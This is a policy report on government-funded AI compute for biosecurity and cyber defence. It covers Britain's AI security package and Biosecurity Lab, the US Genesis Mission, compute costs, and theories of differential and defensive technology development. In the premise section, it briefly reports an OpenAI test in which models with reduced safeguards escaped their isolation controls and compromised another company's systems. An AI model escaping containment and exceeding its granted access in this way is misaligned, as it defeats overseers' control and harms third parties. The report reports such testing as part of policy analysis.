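# Government-funded AI compute for biosecurity and cyber defence: the national security case and the evidence

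## The proposal, its terms and its five premises

Government-funded AI compute for biosecurity and cyber defence is a policy in which a state pays for advanced computing power, or for the use of AI models that run on it, so that researchers and security teams can protect the public from engineered pathogens and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Governments already paid for AI computing, mostly for university research, but the security purpose is newer. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which announced a spending package, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the task as "staying ahead of emerging threats, from cyber attacks to biological risks". Critics reply that such research can spread dangerous capabilities, that defenders are often short of something other than computing power, or that companies can supply it better.

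### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) include services and infrastructure in the term, but add that in discussions of AI it often means the specialised chips that fill data centres, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). A common unit is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour. A thousand GPUs running for a day provide 24,000 GPU-hours.

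Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations over a body of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Running the finished model on new input is called inference. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that one training run takes far more compute than one inference, but that inference uses most AI compute because so many people use the models. They cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. Nagar and Eaves point out that extra compute during inference can also improve models' answers to difficult problems, especially in mathematics and programming.

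Defenders need both, in different proportions. A laboratory that wants a new biological design tool (an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules) needs many chips for training and far fewer afterwards. A team checking a country's software for flaws can use an existing model but has to run it over vast amounts of code, and again whenever the code changes. A supercomputer suits the laboratory, but the software team may get more from a steady supply of inference on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Companies own most of these models.

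### Three ways for a state to provide it

A state can own machines, buy time in the cloud, or obtain access to a company's models.

Owning a supercomputer gives a government the most control, because it decides who may use the machine and can keep sensitive work on it. The UK government, for example, announced in June 2026 that it would put £750 million into a national AI supercomputer, including £400 million for chips. But chips lose value as newer ones appear, and a supercomputer does not come with a frontier model. Its users must train their own or run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone, including attackers, can download, run and modify.

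Cloud time is quicker to arrange. The state rents chips from a company, or subsidises researchers who do. Chinese cities offer vouchers that cut the cost by 40 to 50 percent for AI start-ups and research, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024). Sastry and colleagues note that such credits require no new institution and draw on the cloud companies' expertise, but strengthen the largest of those companies. Most countries would be relying on foreign companies, which exposes them to espionage, price rises and political interference.

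With model access, the state need not handle any chips. A company supplies model credits, which are prepaid use of its AI models, in place of cash or hardware. It may also add trusted access, which lets vetted defenders use a model or function that it withholds from the public. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the two companies have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits and model access, not cash. Model access is the most direct route to frontier models, but also the easiest for somebody else to cut off. Kelley (2026) reported in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* that in June 2026 more than 30 people from industry and academia had to ask the US administration to free an Anthropic model, partly because they wanted to patch network vulnerabilities.

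Most real programmes are mixtures. The US National AI Research Resource pilot, for example, combines government supercomputers with cloud credits donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

### Misuse, dual use and proliferation

Catastrophic biological misuse means the deliberate use of a pathogen or toxin to cause death or illness on a scale that overwhelms a society's ability to respond. People worry most about an engineered disease that spreads from person to person. Catastrophic cyber misuse means attacks on computer systems that disable services a society depends on, such as power, hospitals or payments, widely enough or for long enough to kill many people or do enormous economic damage. Neither term has a fixed threshold.

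In cyber defence, a vulnerability is a flaw in software, an exploit is a way to attack using that flaw, and a patch is a software change that fixes the flaw. In biosecurity, a medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, antibody or diagnostic test for use against a biological threat.

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both protection and attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how AI that speeds up public-health research could also help change the traits of pathogens. Protection and attack overlap even more in software, because finding a vulnerability is the first step towards both patching and exploiting it.

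Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to people who did not have it. It can happen through publication, theft, a leak, the release of an open-weight model, or a fall in the cost of developing the capability from scratch. It differs from uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. A model could reach millions of people and give them very little uplift if it only repeats information already in libraries and the hard part of the task is the laboratory work.

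### Where the idea came from

Governments have long bought large computers for science. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites weather forecasting and climate research, and notes that public bodies procured many of the first supercomputers. AI has since shifted large-scale computing towards private companies. Phillips Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put spending on compute clusters by America's biggest technology companies in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2 percent of US GDP. Governments responded with programmes to help researchers keep up, including the American pilot, Britain's AI Research Resource and the European Union's EuroHPC, which has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 list of the common aims of such programmes included scientific research, wider access, strategic technology and domestic industry,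 but not defence against misuse.

Sastry and colleagues, 19 authors from OpenAI, research institutes and universities, had proposed something similar in February of that year. They discussed "allocation", which means steering AI by influencing who gets compute and for what. One use of allocation is based on differential technological development, a principle from earlier work by Jonas Sandbrink and others. It means bringing forward technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it.

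They argued for defence on the grounds that algorithms and chips keep improving, so any given level of AI capability gets cheaper to reach. A capability that needs a regulated data centre today would therefore eventually need only hardware that nobody can sensibly regulate. If that capability is dangerous, controls on large data centres would delay it but not stop it. Large data centres would still be more powerful than the small machines, however, and society could use some of that power for protection. The authors gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples, and suggested subsidised inference for defenders as one means. The policy would give defenders a head start, meaning a period in which they have a capability before attackers do. The paper offered these ideas as an illustration, and its authors disagreed about which of its measures were desirable.

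When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government promised it priority access to public AI supercomputing. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. *The case for Nightingale Datacentres* (O'Malley, 2026) recounts how Anthropic gave the institute early access to a model called Claude Mythos, after which the institute published a warning about what the model could do. The government had therefore already committed public compute to measuring threats. Paying for compute to build protection against them goes further and needs a longer argument.

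### The five premises

Stated in full, the argument is this:

1. AI is raising the risk of catastrophic biological and cyber misuse.
2. The same AI can strengthen defence.
3. Compute is something defenders lack.
4. Private actors will not supply enough of it for defence.
5. The protection gained outweighs what the research adds to proliferation.

The full case needs all five premises, and they can hold for cyber defence but fail for biosecurity, or the reverse. A good result with software patches is therefore little evidence about vaccines.

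**AI is raising the risk.** The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says only that more capable systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity". Some users appear to intend harm. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. There are also signs that models are capable of attacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint of October 2026, describes an internal test in which the company's own models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. The main doubt is about uplift, meaning whether a real attacker would get further with AI than without it, which neither the requests nor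 the test shows. Controlled trials can test this for biology by comparing people who have AI with people who do not. For cyber, the best evidence comes from competitions and from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people test attack and defence safely. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so some of the evidence has to come from forecasts.

**The same AI can strengthen defence.** OpenAI says that defenders are in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give them an advantage. OpenAI also sells the models it wants defenders to use, so the claim needs independent support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes tools that favour defenders, and faster patching, among its research priorities, which suggests that experts think the advantage is possible but not yet secure. The 2026 paper *Small models, big threats* raises the hardest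 objection, which concerns biology. It warns that even if public institutions have far more compute, designing and deploying a bioweapon may be much easier than making a vaccine and getting it to a population. This objection is about the offence-defence balance, which is how far a technology makes attack easier or harder relative to protection. Theory can help identify when extra compute should tip that balance, but laboratory results, competitions and the record of repairs to real software are needed to show whether it does so in practice.

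**Defenders lack compute.** Researchers in general have much less of it than industry. Nagar and Eaves calculated in 2025 that the American pilot supplied the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and judged this likely too little for the country's research community. But a shortage among academics does not show that a vaccine team or a hospital's security staff lacks compute too. They may be held back more by a lack of skilled people, or by rules, maintenance or manufacturing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters of GPUs, perhaps with better software, support and training. OpenAI's own blueprint cites the decades-old problems of weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. Synthesis screening, which means checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences and customers for legitimacy before the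 DNA is made, also has a gap outside federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close it, which would take a law but very little compute. The useful evidence for this premise is a record of what defensive projects used and where they got stuck, including emergency efforts such as the COVID-19 computing consortium.

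**Private actors will not supply enough.** This premise rests on the economic argument about public goods. If a vaccine stops an epidemic, people who paid nothing for it are safer too, so its maker cannot charge for all the good it does and will invest too little. Companies also have other uses for their chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that divides its compute between stronger models, safety research and customers, where a unit used for one is unavailable to the others. The model's starting point gives safety 5 percent, but that figure is an assumption, not a measurement. Companies are already offering defenders credits and access, which counts against the premise. In Britain, these offers are worth up to twice the government's own £100 million for the lab. The public-goods argument is also weaker for cyber than for biology, since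 a bank that secures its network keeps much of the benefit. Official documents and company commitments can show who pays for what, but not what companies would have given if the state had stayed out, and past emergencies are only a rough guide to that.

**The protection outweighs the proliferation.** Sastry and colleagues, who favour subsidised compute in principle, concede that poorly overseen scientific funding has sometimes paid for unjustifiably risky research. They also mention requiring developers to open-source defensive technology built with subsidised compute, which would spread protection widely but would also spread dangerous technology if anyone misjudged what counts as defensive. The most serious worry is that a dangerous result can leak or be copied immediately and irreversibly, while the protection it was meant to provide takes years to reach the public. Oversight might reduce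 that risk, but the rules are hard to write. The United States issued a new policy on risky pathogen research in 2026, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared its vague wording would cause confusion.

This comparison should count only the protection and proliferation that the public money adds. Government research adds little to proliferation if attackers will soon have the same capability anyway, for example from an open-weight model, and it adds little protection if a company would have built the defence anyway. Measurements of how fast capabilities spread can help estimate how soon attackers will have them, and the histories of biodefence laboratories and leaked exploits show how protective work has gone wrong before. No one can observe the net effect directly, so the answer will rest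 partly on expert judgement.

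## Official documents: what governments have funded and why

Britain has made the clearest commitment of public money to this purpose. On 24 October 2026, four days before his first Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced four programmes worth £415 million under the heading "AI Security". The United States has promised far more for AI in science, but biosecurity and software security are only two of that funding's many aims. Official documents are good evidence of what ministers intended and how much they promised, but poor evidence of results, partly because most of these programmes have barely begun. The documents also seldom separate spending on computing power from spending on salaries, laboratories and software, so they don't show how much compute defenders will get.

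### Britain's security package

HM Treasury listed the four programmes and the amount for each. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) reported two more items from the Budget itself, which bring the total to £479 million.

| Programme | Public money | What it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for the AI Biosecurity Lab, and £65m for biological surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens |
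| AI Security Institute | £120m extra | Testing new AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m challenge fund for British firms |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Detecting and responding to AI systems that act outside their intended controls |
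| Cyber security in public services | £24m | Hospitals, schools and local authorities, among others |

Koopman put the whole AI package at more than £700 million. The rest includes spending on industrial policy, such as £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies.

The Treasury also gave both security and industrial reasons. It said that AI would bring its economic benefits only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber and biological threats, and that the package would give investors confidence to build in Britain. It also wanted the country to depend less on overseas technology. Narayan, the AI minister, said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." These aims can conflict. More than 40 percent of the Cyber Shield money is for a fund to support British innovators, but a hospital that wanted only the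 best protection might buy it from an American company.

None of the six items has a published figure for compute. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) adds together the two largest cyber programmes. Both will presumably need a lot of inference, because they will run AI over other people's systems, but the Treasury did not say which models they would use or who would supply the chips. It did say that the Cyber Shield would include early work on a regulatory sandbox, where firms can try out new products under a regulator's supervision. The sandbox is for AI agents that defend critical infrastructure, the public sector and industry. If the government thinks it needs a sandbox, compute is probably not the only thing holding those agents back.

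The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had planned to give the AI Security Institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. If the extra £120 million covers the same four years, it raises the institute's budget by half. The institute mostly tests AI systems, so this money funds research into whether the threat is real more than direct protection against it.

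Britain also spends on biological defence that needs little compute. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, which covers the year to July 2026, lists among the government's achievements the opening of Moderna's mRNA vaccine factory at Harwell and a pledge of significant investment in a network of National Biosecurity Centres. Any benefit from the new Lab will depend heavily on places like these, because a vaccine proposed by a computer still has to be manufactured.

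### The AI Biosecurity Lab and its suppliers

The Cabinet Office gave the Lab two initial tasks, detecting emerging biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The Lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes that philanthropists will add to its funds. Its public partners include the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The medicines regulator will work with it on how to regulate AI-designed drugs. As Stan noted, the announcement named no director, site or start date, and gave no timeframe for spending the Lab's £100 million.

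The Cabinet Office explicitly described only OpenAI's contribution as compute. OpenAI promised £100 million in compute and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its AI models of biology. Google DeepMind will join research projects, but committed only to "look to provide" access to its own models.

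In Britain's flagship AI biosecurity project, the government supplies money and two American companies supply most of the AI, so it is not a straightforward case of a government buying compute for defenders. This arrangement is in tension with Narayan's remark about overseas technology. It also means that the Lab will rely on the developers of some of the models whose risks it exists to address. The Cabinet Office said that the Lab's research would cover biological risks "enabled by advances in AI", and both suppliers have made such advances.

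This conflict of interest need not corrupt the Lab's work, since someone designing a vaccine has little reason to flatter the company whose model helped. It becomes more serious if the Lab has to judge whether a supplier's model is dangerous, or whether the money would have done more good in a conventional laboratory. An unwelcome answer to either question could lose the supplier business, and the supplier could respond by giving the Lab fewer credits in the next round. The Cabinet Office promised details of the advisory committee later but announced no rules on conflicts of interest. One protection is that the AI Security Institute, which has its own public budget, already tests the companies' models.

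### Britain's public supercomputers

The UK government owns a good deal of AI compute, but it bought most of it for reasons other than biosecurity and cyber defence. The AI Research Resource is a group of machines and services for researchers. Its £300 million first phase paid for two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government promised more than £1 billion to make the resource 20 times larger by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The expansion will combine government machines with rented cloud capacity.

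DSIT divided access into tracks, including one for general use by academics, companies and public bodies, and another for scientific missions such as fusion, materials, medical research and engineering biology. The AI Security Institute has its own track and decides how to use it. DSIT's reason is that the institute needs reliable compute in a trusted environment to "operate independently, flexibly, and at scale". This bears directly on the security case, because the institute would be in a weak position if it had to borrow compute from the companies it inspects.

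In the roadmap's one other reference to defence against misuse, DSIT said it would use the resource to respond quickly to urgent needs, including public health threats and security scenarios. American officials proposed something similar after COVID-19, called a National Strategic Computing Reserve. DSIT did not say how much capacity it would hold ready or whose work it would interrupt.

Public machines have also supported security research through open competition. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited proposals for short projects on Isambard-AI in four areas, including AI for biosciences and AI for defence and national security. The call opened on 30 June 2025 and closed a week later. Applicants needed experience of using GPUs for frontier AI research and had to give some evidence that their progress was "limited by scale of compute, not expertise".

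That criterion is a small test of the premise that defenders lack compute, because applicants had to show the shortage that most official documents simply assert. The call could only reveal shortages among eligible applicants, who had to belong to a British university or public research organisation. A hospital's security team or a small vaccine company could not apply on its own. An independent panel judged the proposals, but the call cannot show how many good defence projects came forward or what they achieved.

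DSIT's broader evidence of shortage is stronger but less specific. DSIT reported that public research systems were "routinely oversubscribed", so some researchers looked elsewhere or limited their ambitions. Most of the systems were also due to reach end of life within 18 months. Academic biosecurity researchers queue for the same systems, so they probably face a shortage too, but other defenders may not.

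Other governments are also buying public compute. DSIT said the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates had each committed billions, and described the European Union's EuroHPC as a source of shared machines for researchers and businesses. It did not present any of this spending as protection against engineered pathogens or AI-assisted attacks. A government can later use a general-purpose machine for defence, so the rules for using it matter more than the stated reason for buying it.

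### The Genesis Mission and other American plans

The main American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up science with AI. It brings together federal supercomputers, laboratories and datasets under the White House's science office. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* sets out 33 challenges developed by more than 15 federal agencies, ranging from childhood cancer to fusion energy. Nine come under the heading of protecting the nation from emerging threats. Of those, six concern nuclear or conventional weapons, nuclear materials or nuclear emergencies, one concerns space, and only two closely match the case for biosecurity and cyber defence.

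One of them is the early detection and attribution of biological threats, where attribution means working out who or what caused an outbreak. The plan divides the work among agencies. For example, the Department of Agriculture protects the food supply, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology develops methods for DNA synthesis screening that others can verify. The planners hope to speed up detection, response and countermeasures, and to deter attackers by making investigators more likely to identify them. Deterrence does nothing against natural outbreaks and may do little against attackers who do not mind being caught.

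The other is "software understanding", the ability to verify what a program will do under all conditions. The agencies argue that American infrastructure depends on old and third-party software that nobody can properly check, and they cite past compromises including SolarWinds and Log4j. Experts currently do much of this work by hand. The agencies propose pairing AI agents with mathematical tools. The agents would break a large question about a program into smaller ones and choose the tools to answer them. The tools use strict deduction, so the result would be evidence and not just a model's output. The planners quote experts' estimates that a mature set of tools would improve capabilities by 10 to 100 times, and would take decades to build by traditional methods but only years with AI. They do not name the experts or explain how they reached these numbers, so the estimates are best read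 as ambitions.

The software plan also gives a reason for public provision other than price. The Department of Homeland Security can supply sensitive datasets that commercial models cannot otherwise reach, and the Department of Energy can supply high-performance computing. If information about a weakness in a power station, for example, is too sensitive to send to a company's data centre, even a cheap commercial service is no help. The government could still ask the company to install its model on a government machine, but it would need to have a secure machine available.

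The Genesis Mission had no defined budget for its first months. Then, in July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a congressional committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. The money will come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). It will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities, so the $5 billion is not a budget for compute or for defence. Kratsios said at the same hearing that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, and members of Congress asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up. A biosecurity researcher could therefore gain access to better AI but lose the grant that paid for their laboratory work.

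The NSF also leads the National AI Research Resource pilot, which serves science and education generally. Some other federal compute has a direct biodefence purpose, notably a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

Outside government, the most specific American request came in July 2026 from a commission at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. In the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the commissioners made AI the sixteenth technology priority of their Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan they first published in 2021. They called for investment in six areas:

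- surveillance and forecasting of disease in people, animals, plants and the environment
- diagnostics and the discovery of countermeasures
- forensic tools that can tell natural sequences from ones that AI has generated
- watermarks and other ways to trace the output of biological design tools
- secure facilities for testing AI models before release
- screening and monitoring of DNA synthesis and automated laboratories

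The commissioners attached no sums to this list, and they did not ask for compute as such. They said defenders would need "secure access to state-of-the-art AI systems", cleaned and organised biological datasets, and people trained in both AI and biodefence. They also wanted the datasets, test facilities and experts in place before a crisis. Testing or running a model requires compute, but a government that bought only chips would meet a fairly small part of the request.

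The Commission's paper claims that models built for biology can handle surveillance data and predict protein structures faster and more cheaply than any earlier method. It bases this claim on two OpenAI announcements about OpenAI's own products, which weakens the paper as independent support for the policy. The claim may well be true, but evidence from laboratories that do not sell the models would be better.

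### What £100 million would buy

The British government has not said how much of the Lab's £100 million will go on compute, but it is easy to work out what the entire sum could buy. Moon (2026), in *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, gave the dollar value. Suppose that renting one H100, the chip that Isambard-AI uses, costs $2.50 an hour. This is an assumed price, and real ones vary with the supplier, the length of the contract and the demand for chips. Then:

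$134 million ÷ $2.50 per GPU-hour = 53.6 million GPU-hours

53.6 million GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 6,100 GPUs for one year

The money would rent slightly more GPUs for a year than the 5,444 in Isambard-AI. If the price were $2 an hour per GPU, it would rent about 7,600, and at $4 about 3,800.

The Lab will get much less than this, because it has to employ scientists and pay for experiments, and it will surely last longer than a year. If it spent half its money on compute and spread that over four years, it could keep about 760 chips running. That cluster would be useful for training specialised biological models but far too small to train a general-purpose frontier model. The full £100 million is about one five-thousandth of what America's biggest technology companies are spending on compute clusters in 2026.

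Buying machines might be cheaper than renting them. Isambard-AI could supply about 238 million GPU-hours in five years of continuous use. Dividing the entire £300 million for the AI Research Resource's first phase, which also paid for Dawn, by those hours gives about $1.70 per GPU-hour, or about $2.10 at a more realistic 80 percent use. These figures overstate the cost of ownership by including Dawn, but may also understate it by leaving out electricity and staff. The comparison is too rough to settle whether buying is cheaper, but it suggests that a state saves money by owning chips only if it keeps them busy, which is a problem for a machine that officials want to hold in reserve for emergencies.

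Model credits are harder to value. The Cabinet Office added the companies' £200 million to the government's £100 million and described the Lab as having up to £300 million in backing, as if the two were interchangeable. But companies usually count credits at list price, and large customers often pay less. If the Lab could have negotiated a 30 percent discount, £100 million in credits would replace only £70 million in cash. The Lab also cannot use credits to pay a virologist or buy a freezer, or spend one company's credits on a rival's better model. It gets no value from credits it doesn't use.

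The gift also costs the giver less than its face value. A company that lets the Lab use its model pays for the extra electricity and chip time, while the list price also has to cover profit and the cost of training the model. If the extra cost were half the list price, a £100 million gift would cost £50 million, and less if some credits went unused. The same caution applies to Nvidia's pledge, which Stan also reported, of computing power with a face value of $250 million (about £187 million) for British AI safety research.

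Trusted access is the only part of the offers that could be worth more than cash, because even a large compute cluster would be a poor substitute for a team that needs a model the public cannot buy.

### Public money and public machines

There are two well-known arguments about whether private actors will supply enough compute for defence. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, from Vanderbilt University, argues for public AI on the grounds of public goods and the need for independence from vendors. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, replied in a critique that the state is slow and that companies already offer access. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because who should pay for defensive compute is a separate decision from who should own it.

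The public-goods argument is about who should pay. It gives the state a reason to fund a vaccine developer, but not necessarily to run a data centre, because the developer could spend a government grant on Amazon's cloud. The independence argument concerns ownership, and would hold even if companies gave defenders free access to all the compute they could use.

Concerns about independence are well founded. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan from June 2026, describes how the company gives governments, laboratories and other vetted institutions access to its models for the life sciences. OpenAI keeps the ability to "narrow or revoke access as circumstances change". It needs this power in case an institution turns out to be untrustworthy, but the power also leaves a public laboratory exposed to changes in the company's policy or finances. OpenAI also forbids users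 to work on dangerous gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that could make it more harmful, and it takes its definition of such research from an American executive order or whatever American framework replaces it. The ban is sensible, but the British Lab will get its OpenAI models through this programme, so a decision in Washington about what counts as dangerous could change what British scientists may do with them.

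The US government can also interfere more bluntly, as it did in June 2026 with the Anthropic model that Americans wanted to use for patching networks. A foreign laboratory would have had less influence than those Americans did.

Owning chips solves only part of this problem. Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, may be good enough to search for many software flaws or analyse genetic sequences. But when a task needs the best model, the government still depends on a company. A sensible test for any public machine is whether the defensive work could continue, though more slowly, if the government suddenly lost access to the company's model.

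The British government's own account supports the critics on speed. DSIT admitted in its roadmap that the allocation of public compute had "too often been slow and fragmented", and that it had favoured keeping machines busy over achieving results. The planned twentyfold expansion will take until 2030. OpenAI released its biology model GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, announced a biodefence programme based on it in May and had started a separate route for governments by June. Defenders who have to wait years for compute will gain little from a head start that lasts months.

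However, the state can sometimes move quickly. Officials gave applicants to the 2025 Isambard-AI call only a week and promised a rapid decision, which they could do because the machine already existed. Much of the delay comes from procurement and construction, which favours renting compute when the need is sudden or having some ready beforehand. The delay is a weaker argument against public money, since a government can also pay for cloud time or model access quickly.

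The companies' offers are the best evidence that private actors will pay without help from the state. OpenAI announced its biodefence programme five months before Britain announced the Lab, so at least some of the access did not depend on British money. But companies can use free offers to win customers in a new market, and no company has promised to continue its offer for as long as the threat lasts. The British announcement included no end date for the credits and no minimum for Anthropic's.

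OpenAI asked governments to fund laboratories and other facilities for validation and testing, modern procurement, manufacturing and the capacity to increase production in an emergency. It did not ask for government supercomputers. This suits OpenAI, which would rather governments used its models than built alternatives, but the company also gave a substantive reason, that "biology is physical" and depends on laboratories, materials, factories and clinics. The Commission on Biodefense, which sells no models, likewise asked for much more than computing. For biological countermeasures, the documents therefore make a stronger case for public spending on testing and producing candidates than on the computing used to find them.

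In cyber defence, legal liability is an alternative to subsidy. Koopman reported that ministers will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches and on how to tackle insecure technology at its source. If software makers had to pay for the damage their flaws cause, they would have a reason to buy the compute to find those flaws themselves. Public money would then matter mainly where nobody can be made to pay, as with free software maintained by volunteers, or where a hospital or local council would have to pay. But liability would take years to change behaviour, and attacks will continue in the meantime.

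The case for publicly owned compute is strongest for testing AI models and for work on data too sensitive to leave government control. A company can supply excellent tools for both, but a government that relies on them is not independent of their supplier.

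## Theory: when extra compute favours the defender

Extra compute can help an attacker find a software flaw just as well as it helps a defender, so a government that pays for defensive compute needs a reason to expect defenders to gain more. The government might create an advantage by speeding up protective technologies or by letting defenders use new models first. Or defenders might gain more from scale itself, even if attackers' resources grow just as fast. Theory alone can't show how large these effects are, but it helps to identify what is worth measuring.

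### Differential technological development

The principle that Sastry and colleagues borrowed for their compute proposal goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) used it to advise research funders and regulators to consider delaying technologies that increase a risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. A safety technology reduces risk by changing the risky technology itself, as coded locks on nuclear weapons do. A defensive technology, such as a seat belt, limits the damage without changing the basic technology. A substitute, such as solar power, provides the same benefit with less risk. Compute for vaccines or software repair mostly supports defensive technologies.

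In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors, reviews the history of bans on dangerous technology and concludes that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, or when few people want it. They tend to fail when small groups can develop it cheaply and out of sight. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed because code is easy to copy. AI models, at least once trained, look more like encryption than uranium enrichment. If a dangerous capability is going to arrive anyway, governments may still be able to influence which other technologies arrive before it.

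One objection is that nobody, including a grant committee, can reliably tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet scientist who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

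Sandberg replies that prediction is often but not always unreliable. It is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as it plainly does in research that makes a pathogen more transmissible. It is also easier when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. A funder can also ask two questions that Moulange recommends in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, both from Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation: how long would a rival state need to weaponise this technology after learning of it, and how long would a well-resourced terrorist group need?

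This reply works better for individual projects than for compute. Sandberg concedes that general-purpose technologies are especially hard to judge, and GPUs are highly general-purpose. Differential development is therefore a good argument for giving compute to a specific DNA-screening system, but a weak one for a large "AI and biology" allocation that researchers can use as they choose.

A funder also has to be able to change the timing. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that this is sometimes possible, and *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) kept that conclusion but gave the idea a new name. Sandberg thinks changing the timing is most feasible in neglected fields, where the first investments often bring the largest gains. That counts against using public compute on problems that already get a lot of attention from drug companies.

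### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a more optimistic and more political version in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, short for "acceleration" preceded by a "d" that can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin is uneasy about slowing technology down in general, and wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself, especially without relying on a powerful central authority. He argues that open societies do better when defence is easy, citing Switzerland as an example.

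In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) admires Buterin's essay but points out that it does not really specify what should change in the market, even though Buterin accepts that the pursuit of profit will not produce enough defensive technology. Nielsen mentions the public-goods problem, which could justify public funding, though Buterin's suspicion of central power makes the state an awkward sponsor.

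The idea has attracted some private money. Alongside an interview with Buterin, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours advertised a programme that offered founders of defensive technology companies 12 weeks of living expenses in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. Developing a vaccine costs far more, and larger projects can be set aside after years of work. Moulange cites a tuberculosis vaccine that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing and then essentially shelved in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

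Moulange supports defensive acceleration but thinks its advocates neglect two difficult steps. The first is choosing the technology. Protein design, for example, is about as useful for making a disease worse as for treating it. Moulange argues that a tool that helps both sides equally is not good enough in biology, because attackers already have the advantage. The second step is getting the tool into use, since "the tool isn't the defence." Researchers often publish a model, write that it will accelerate vaccine development, and never check whether any vaccine developer wanted it.

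Moulange proposes treating adoption as part of the project. Funders would confirm that defenders want a tool, give them early prototypes, and measure whether their work improves, ideally in randomised trials like those that test whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. For a compute programme, this would mean judging success by what defenders accomplish rather than by GPU-hours used, since a badly chosen project can use as many hours as a good one.

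### Differential access

A third idea concerns who gets a technology once it exists. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed "differential access" to AI with cyber capabilities. Developers would make low-risk tools widely available, restrict riskier ones to vetted users, and withhold the most dangerous by default. In all three cases, they would give defenders priority. The trusted access that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer is an example.

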